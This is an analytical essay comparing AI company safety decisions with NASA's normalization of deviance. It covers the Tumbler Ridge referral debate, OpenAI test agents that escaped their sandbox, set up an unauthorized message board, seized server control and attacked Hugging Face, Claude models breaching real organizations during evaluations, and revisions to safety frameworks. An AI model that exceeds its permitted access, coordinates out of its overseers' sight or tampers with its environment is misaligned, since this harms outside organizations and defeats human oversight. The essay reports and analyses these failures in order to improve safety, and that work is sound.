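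The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes a more specific case, reported by the Wall Street Journal. In summer 2025 OpenAI classified GPT-5 as high-risk because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding troubling answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that fall. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. If the report is accurate, this looks much like NASA's reclassification of foam strikes, in which the official label changed while evidence of a problem kept arriving. But OpenAI may have had new test results that justified the lower rating, and it is still unclear whether chatbots add much to what people can already find online.

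### The decision not to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user, for describing scenes of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then a teaching assistant and five children at a school, and then herself.

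OpenAI confirmed to reporters ten days after the shooting that it had considered a referral, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. It had decided against one because its rules required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

Who made the decision, and against whose advice, is disputed. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, summarizing a later Journal article, reports that some employees took the messages as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the authorities, but leaders refused. In 30 complaints filed in September 2026, people who were at the school alleged that investigators had found a credible threat and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, had overruled the investigators,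 according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision with Altman's approval. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. Kwon called the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false" and said the investigators reported to Kwon himself. In the statement NPR quoted, he did not deny that they had recommended a call.

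British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province relies on the Journal's sources for its claim that leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit therefore adds no independent evidence about the decision. A call also might not have been enough. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

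Mint also describes a summer 2025 meeting where staff reviewed about ten cases to decide when to involve the police. Investigators wanted to report far more users than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI usually did. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for privacy. OpenAI said that reporting too many users could also do harm, because an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had role-played one for hours and uploaded a map of his school, and employees know of no violence by him since.

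Waiting a day would have harmed nobody at NASA, so the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe. A police visit can harm an innocent teenager, which is a reason to ask investigators for some proof before they report a user. If one in 200 of the users they wanted to report would otherwise have attacked someone, police would visit 199 people who were no danger for each attacker. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting, but nobody has published the real ratio. OpenAI's rule also required the danger to be imminent, so a user months away from an attack couldn't meet it, however alarming their messages were.

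After the shooting, Altman apologized for not alerting the police. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its protocols for contacting police and give them a direct contact, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. It has also said it would report the same account today.

### Warnings lost and warnings rejected

| Warning or concern | Best evidence | What happened to it |
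|---|---|---|
| Safety approvals for GPT-4, 2022 | Named testimony; Microsoft's confirmation of the India test | Did not reach the board through official channels |
| Leike's objections on priorities and computing power | Named testimony | Leaders heard and rejected them |
| Aschenbrenner's memo on security | Named testimony | Reached the board; its effect is unclear |
| Criticism by departing staff | Company documents | An unknown amount went unspoken |
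| Rushed tests of GPT-4o | Anonymous reports, partly conceded by a tester | The launch went ahead on schedule |
| GPT-5's troubling answers on biology | Anonymous reports | OpenAI lowered the risk rating |
| Van Rootselaar's messages | Company statement on the decision; anonymous reports on the dissent | OpenAI considered a referral and rejected it |

Barkett and colleagues cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence of structural secrecy at AI companies. Leike's case does not fit well, because he ran a team with a public mandate and had argued with the leadership for some time before he left. If Toner is right that Altman gave directors false information, structural secrecy is also the wrong term for the board's difficulty. To prevent a repeat, a company would have to give its directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

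In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that its caution over GPT-2, a much weaker model that it had released in stages in 2019, had proved unnecessary. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reported. He defended the staged release as reasonable given what people knew in 2019. He also objected that OpenAI seemed to be reversing the burden of proof by treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's harmless release is little evidence that a far more capable model is safe, just as shuttle flights in mild weather were little evidence that a launch in the cold would be safe.

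Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left by August 2024. The figure came from Kokotajlo, who described people giving up one by one. OpenAI replaced some of them and moved others' work to different teams, so the count does not measure how much safety research it lost. But as at OceanGate, those who left included people who had argued with the leadership and knew what had already been tried.

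## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: early signals before AI agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. More than six weeks earlier, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission.

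Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research also investigated at OpenAI's request, but they covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR (2026) wrote that its task did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The early signals all came before 7 July, so nobody outside the company has published a check on how it handled them.

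### Three signals before the attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure everything the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. An internal server supplied agents with software packages, and from 12 May they also used it to leave messages for one another.

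| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which OpenAI has not named | Unclear |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call responders, who trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board | No need to stop the test |
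| 4–6 July | The server fails, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | The leaders of the response, who do not know about the message board | A security flaw to patch |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI has not named who approved this | The patches are enough |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody | |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, which announced the attack a day earlier | Staff checking on OpenAI's data | OpenAI may be a victim |
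| 20 July | Responders compare evidence with Hugging Face | The response team | OpenAI's own agents were probably involved |

The team noticed the agents in May, within about two weeks of the first message. But the message board stayed in use until July, and OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, that the wider implications were "not yet understood" when it restarted its tests in July.

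It is unclear what would have required the team to escalate. OpenAI had an incident plan, but it wrote in August that misbehavior by agents did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. It is now adding a procedure that lists behaviors staff must report, including unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. These examples cover what the team saw in May.

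Ignoring a report of erosion at NASA did not make the next flight's O-rings any worse. By ignoring a report, OpenAI may also have made the hazard itself worse. It trained the model that led the attack during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their environment, and that this may have made the model more likely to tamper in tests.

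The responders on 27 June knew more than a network traffic alarm would have shown, because they had connected the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". There is a reasonable case for that advice, since a hacking test normally sets off some alarms and OpenAI's staff were used to models that cheat on their tasks. But agents had no permission to use the server as a message board, and OpenAI later found that the agents had taken administrator control of it the evening before.

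OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, so it is unclear whether they thought the activity was harmless, doubted their authority to stop the test, or worried about delaying it. The investigators of both shuttle accidents published testimony or e-mails that answered such questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning by any of its employees.

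The word "required" resembles Linda Ham's question during Columbia's flight about whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures of the wing. In both cases the work went on unless somebody could show a need to interrupt it. OpenAI's new rules reverse this for the most serious alerts. The company expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the responders had already established that the activity was real.

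Eight days later, after the server had failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. The compromise was serious enough to reach the company's leaders, but the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them, although responders had found the board on 27 June. This looks like structural secrecy. One team had seen agents break the rules in May, other staff had traced the message board in June, and in July the leaders knew about the failed server.

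The leaders treated the incident as a software flaw. Responders took the server offline, removed the agents' access, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they set up a new message board the same day.

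A stricter rule would have required someone to explain the agents' behavior before the tests resumed. OpenAI's August plan lists approving when to restore a system among the decisions that need a clear owner.

### A week to recognize its own agents

METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaving models during its cybersecurity tests. It acknowledged this on 29 October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

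According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, puts the first contact at around 20 July. The dates may differ because a routine customer inquiry did not count as contact between the two investigations. Either way, OpenAI had watched its own agents reach the internet, and nobody seems to have asked on 17 July whether they might be the attackers.

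OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face because of something else they did. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which had not been used in the attack. Responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched the ones it had replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by then. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and said that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

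OpenAI concluded that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before the attack began, by repairing the server and starting again, which did not prevent the attack. An earlier response of the same kind might also have failed.

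OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is only partly fair. Nobody in May or June had seen a group of agents attack another company, and OpenAI describes this as the first known case. But the team in May could know that agents were on the internet against OpenAI's rules without foreseeing the attack, and that was a reason to investigate at the time.

OpenAI could stop a model when it recognized that the model's behavior was the problem. In an earlier post, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for taking a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. On 5 July, the people in charge thought a server had been compromised, so they took the server offline.

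OpenAI has since replayed the July events with its expanded monitors running, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. The company ran this test itself, after improving the monitors with its knowledge of the incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behavior. A real case in September is better evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Faster alerts alone would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the alert worked and people investigated it.

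### The e-mails to executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times on 29 September (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*). According to DT Next's reprint of the article, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

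The reporters had seen messages, which makes this stronger than an account from memory. But the employees remained anonymous, and what they said about the aftermath depends on their word. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He did not deny the exchange in the remarks the article quoted.

OpenAI's admission on 29 October that its monitors were off during the cybersecurity tests supports the employees' main point, since they had warned about monitoring during tests. The Times does not report whether their e-mails mentioned the cybersecurity tests in particular.

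Unlike the signals of May and June, which apparently stayed among the people who noticed them, these e-mails reached executives, who gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. A better reporting line would have helped with the earlier signals, but it would have done little about executives going ahead despite the e-mails, which is closer to what Jan Leike described when he left OpenAI in 2024.

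According to employees, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. A president is also responsible for launches, so he cannot independently oversee their schedule.

Outsiders who reported security flaws also had trouble. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report languished in the official program until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded. OpenAI then fixed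 the flaw, but a researcher without friends there might not have gotten through.

In November Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns over several years, and that these had reached executives and the board. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* ("OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees") summarizes the report, which relied on five unnamed people. One concern was that too many employees could read internal research documents. The sources also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI said it kept its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. One source said the company had moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work in August.

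### Robinson's essay and California's lawsuit

In October 2026, after more than three years at OpenAI, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's safety framework, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches.

Financial Express reported that Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as it discovers problems. He argued that this no longer worked for systems as capable as today's, and that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one mistake could not lead to a disaster. The repair of 5 July, in which staff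 found a hole, closed it and went back to testing, fits his criticism, although it took place inside the company.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. OpenAI had done both by then.

Robinson's work gave him a close view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but in the passages that Financial Express quotes, he writes about speed and attitude and does not identify an ignored warning. He also called the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that it was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, because of poor security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. Aviation, one of Robinson's models for the AI industry, also produced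 the 737 MAX, so adopting its procedures alone would not be enough.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping their test environment. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

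California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These reports do not amount to 80 attacks. In one incident in the complaint, OpenAI's models allegedly gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, after the internal team had seen agents on the internet and before the attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

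In late September the Times had reported about a dozen attempted or successful breaches and other troubling incidents involving OpenAI. The two totals probably measure different things. Part of the difference may also come from OpenAI's search of its old records, which found cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

OpenAI had little legal reason to tell a regulator about the early signals. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

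### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. All three incidents involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) described the review as a search specifically for signs that models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews.

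OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the tests to between April and July, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic is not known to have had an earlier alert that staff dismissed, but this is not very reassuring because the incidents were rare enough to escape ordinary checking. Someone who read 1,000 of the test runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three incidents.

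Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup. Its prompts had told the models that they had no real internet access, but they did. The company said Claude had acted under "the false belief" that every system it could reach was part of the exercise (Defense One, 2026). It said the models had not deliberately tried to leave the test environment and had pursued only their assigned tasks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that Anthropic treated the events mainly as operational failures, not failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend.

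In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its July announcement had not included, and changed its explanation. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that the company now described the models' conduct as "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness", meaning that they persisted although harm was likely. In one of the four incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.

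The two explanations call for different fixes. If a model acts on false information, the company can correct the prompt and close the connection. If the model had evidence that its targets were real and discounted it, Claude's training also needs work, and configuring the test correctly would only hide the problem. NASA's "turnaround" label for foam strikes had a similar practical effect. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its label toward the explanation that was worse for the company. It had said in July that it would update its account if the details changed.

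A test outside Anthropic found similar behavior. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some involving fake identities. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a misconfigured connection was not to blame. The figures combine both companies' models, so they don't show how many of the actions each one took. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat Anthropic's labels as names for patterns in the record, not as character traits of the models.

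According to the OECD's automated summary, Anthropic temporarily halted training, tightened its security and reorganized some of its work after the incidents. It made those changes within weeks, but only after a competitor's public failure prompted it to investigate.

### Google and Meta

Meta had also disclosed by 26 August that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. By the end of September Google had made a similar disclosure, and the Times reported that models at Google, Meta and Anthropic had attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Neither article mentions earlier internal warnings at Google or Meta, which may not have existed or may not have become public. At OpenAI, the public learned of the 27 June alert only because the company included it in its technical report. The 16-entry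 timeline in the blog post OpenAI published the same day omits the alert and goes from 26 June to 4 July.

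## Rewritten safety commitments at AI companies: learning or normalization?

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. Each revision is an official decision about which risks the company will accept, so it can permit what the previous version ruled out, as NASA's 1983 waiver did for the booster joint. A revision can also correct a rule that was badly drafted or aimed at the wrong danger. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these two kinds of revision apart, because either way the company may now do something it had promised not to do.

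Barkett and colleagues suggest a test for distinguishing learning from normalization of deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company relax when its rivals do should become more entrenched. They call the test partial and leave it to others to apply.

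### Anthropic's rules before 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that matched more dangerous capabilities with stronger safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

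Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed how the company would decide when stronger safeguards were due. Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog (2026).

| Subject | 2023 rule | October 2024 rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full tests | Three months | Six months of improvements to a model | Frequent tests left teams no time for better ones |
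| Safety margin | Tests had to leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold | Informal estimates of how models will improve | The science could not support a precise buffer |
| A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing | At that level, stronger safeguards are unnecessary |
| A model's ability to speed up AI research | No threshold | New threshold | Progress could outpace testing |

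Just before the revision, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Its page of policy updates lists four lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and staff had changed the autonomy tests without amending the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then relaxed the rules broken in the first two lapses, doubling the interval between rounds of tests and dropping the buffer.

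This resembles what NASA did with the O-rings. A company found a departure from its own standard, judged it harmless, and changed the standard to allow it in future. But unlike the O-ring erosion, which was evidence about the joint, a test that finishes three days late is not evidence about the model. Anthropic also published the lapses itself, and version 2.0 of its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far from a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

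Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the threshold for AI research into two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said it did so because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in levels.

In May, version 2.2 narrowed the range of people the ASL-3 security standard had to prevent from stealing a model. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for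 the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. The argument may well be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had a reason to change it that week.

### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It wrote that under the old version it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

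Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must at least match them.

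Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

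The latest safety information pointed toward more caution. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. So Anthropic was becoming less sure that its models were below a threshold when it gave up its pledge to pause. It did not cite this uncertainty as a reason for the rewrite, but it had responded to it by publishing a report, which the old policy did not yet require, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

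In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The policy change also matters because frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

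Even so, version 3.0 doesn't fully fit the pattern Diane Vaughan described. NASA's managers came to believe that the damage was harmless, whereas Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that rivals create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on that comparison. A company that went ahead under these rules would do so knowing that the risk was high. This isn't amoral calculation in the usual sense, since Anthropic says that stopping alone could make the world less safe, but every company in the race can justify continuing in the same way.

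Anthropic added duties in the same revision. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report, which in some cases must go to outside reviewers. Anthropic then updated the policy three times by the end of May. In version 3.1, it made what it called a clarification: its AI research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling the productivity of researchers. The threshold is probably harder to reach under this reading, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic also stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic drew attention to both threshold changes in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so it was not hiding them.

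### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. That version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and to develop the model further only if the rating was "high" or lower. OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document", a phrase Anthropic also uses for its own policy.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, of April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. It says the company will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and that a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what counts as sufficient, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is a smaller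 change than it looks, because the old rule also depended on OpenAI's own ratings.

The larger change was a clause that lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. No incident or research finding explains the clause. OpenAI added it within weeks of dismissing its own caution over GPT-2 and of the report that it had cut testing time.

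In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices. Anthropic also keeps separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about Anthropic appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that these documents contain no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If the same is true elsewhere, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which an internal model led, would fall largely under companies' voluntary documents.

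After that attack, OpenAI tightened its rules. It had previously monitored frontier training runs and internal deployments, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also required stronger isolation from the internet and promised to revise the framework.

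OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This makes no difference to the test, because both reasons are new safety information.

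It is disputed whether OpenAI still has the team that would apply the revised rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### What the test can decide

| Revision | Main change | What had just happened | Which way it points |
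|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Fewer tests and no fixed buffer; new AI research threshold | A review found missed requirements | Undecided: the trigger suggests learning, but several rules became looser |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds; no duty to define tests a level ahead | Anthropic named no event | Learning, weakly |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker | Competition was growing | Normalization |
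| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop as many insiders | The standard was about to apply for the first time | Undecided |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause; public risk reports | Competition; a threshold had become harder to rule out | Normalization for the pledge, undecided for the reports |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Two thresholds redefined; more power for the trust | Readers had queried the wording | Undecided |
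| OpenAI's new rules, August 2026 | More monitoring and isolation | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's abilities | Learning |

The two clearest results for normalization depend more on a revision's content and the reason for it than on its date. Dates alone would be weak evidence because AI companies release models so often. If a rival releases an important model every three weeks on average, the chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given date is about 76% (1 − e^(−30/21)). Anthropic and OpenAI have published eight revised versions between them, and all eight would fall within 30 days after a rival's release about 11% of the time even if the companies ignored each other. Anyone applying the test would have to show that revisions follow releases more closely than randomly chosen dates do, and eight revisions are too few for that.

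A response to competition can also be correct. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause makes the world less safe, dropping the pledge was sensible, but the test would still count it as normalization. The test could also mistake normalization for learning when a revision follows safety information, as version 2.0 did. Anthropic learned that a rule was hard to follow, which is different from learning that the danger was smaller. The test would work better with a third question about whether the new information concerns the hazard or only the burden of the rule.

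Anyone applying the test also has to rely on the companies' own stated reasons. Anthropic was unusually open about competition, and a less open company would score better.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against normalization is that the companies accepted considerable disruption to their work after July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped many of its experiments with Astra until staff could move them to more secure systems. These steps were partly a result of the framework working as intended, since Fortune reports that it had committed OpenAI to pause development at the Critical threshold.

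OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was the first to meet that threshold, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with its most powerful cyber features restricted. It acknowledged that the limits would also stop some businesses and government agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

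OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning about the model, which came on 7 August. That was long enough to build real safeguards, and OpenAI says it built them. But it was a short time for the first model the company had put in its most dangerous category, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most powerful models, then shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. This is the best counterexample in OpenAI's record to the pattern of lost warnings, because staff objected and the release did not go ahead.

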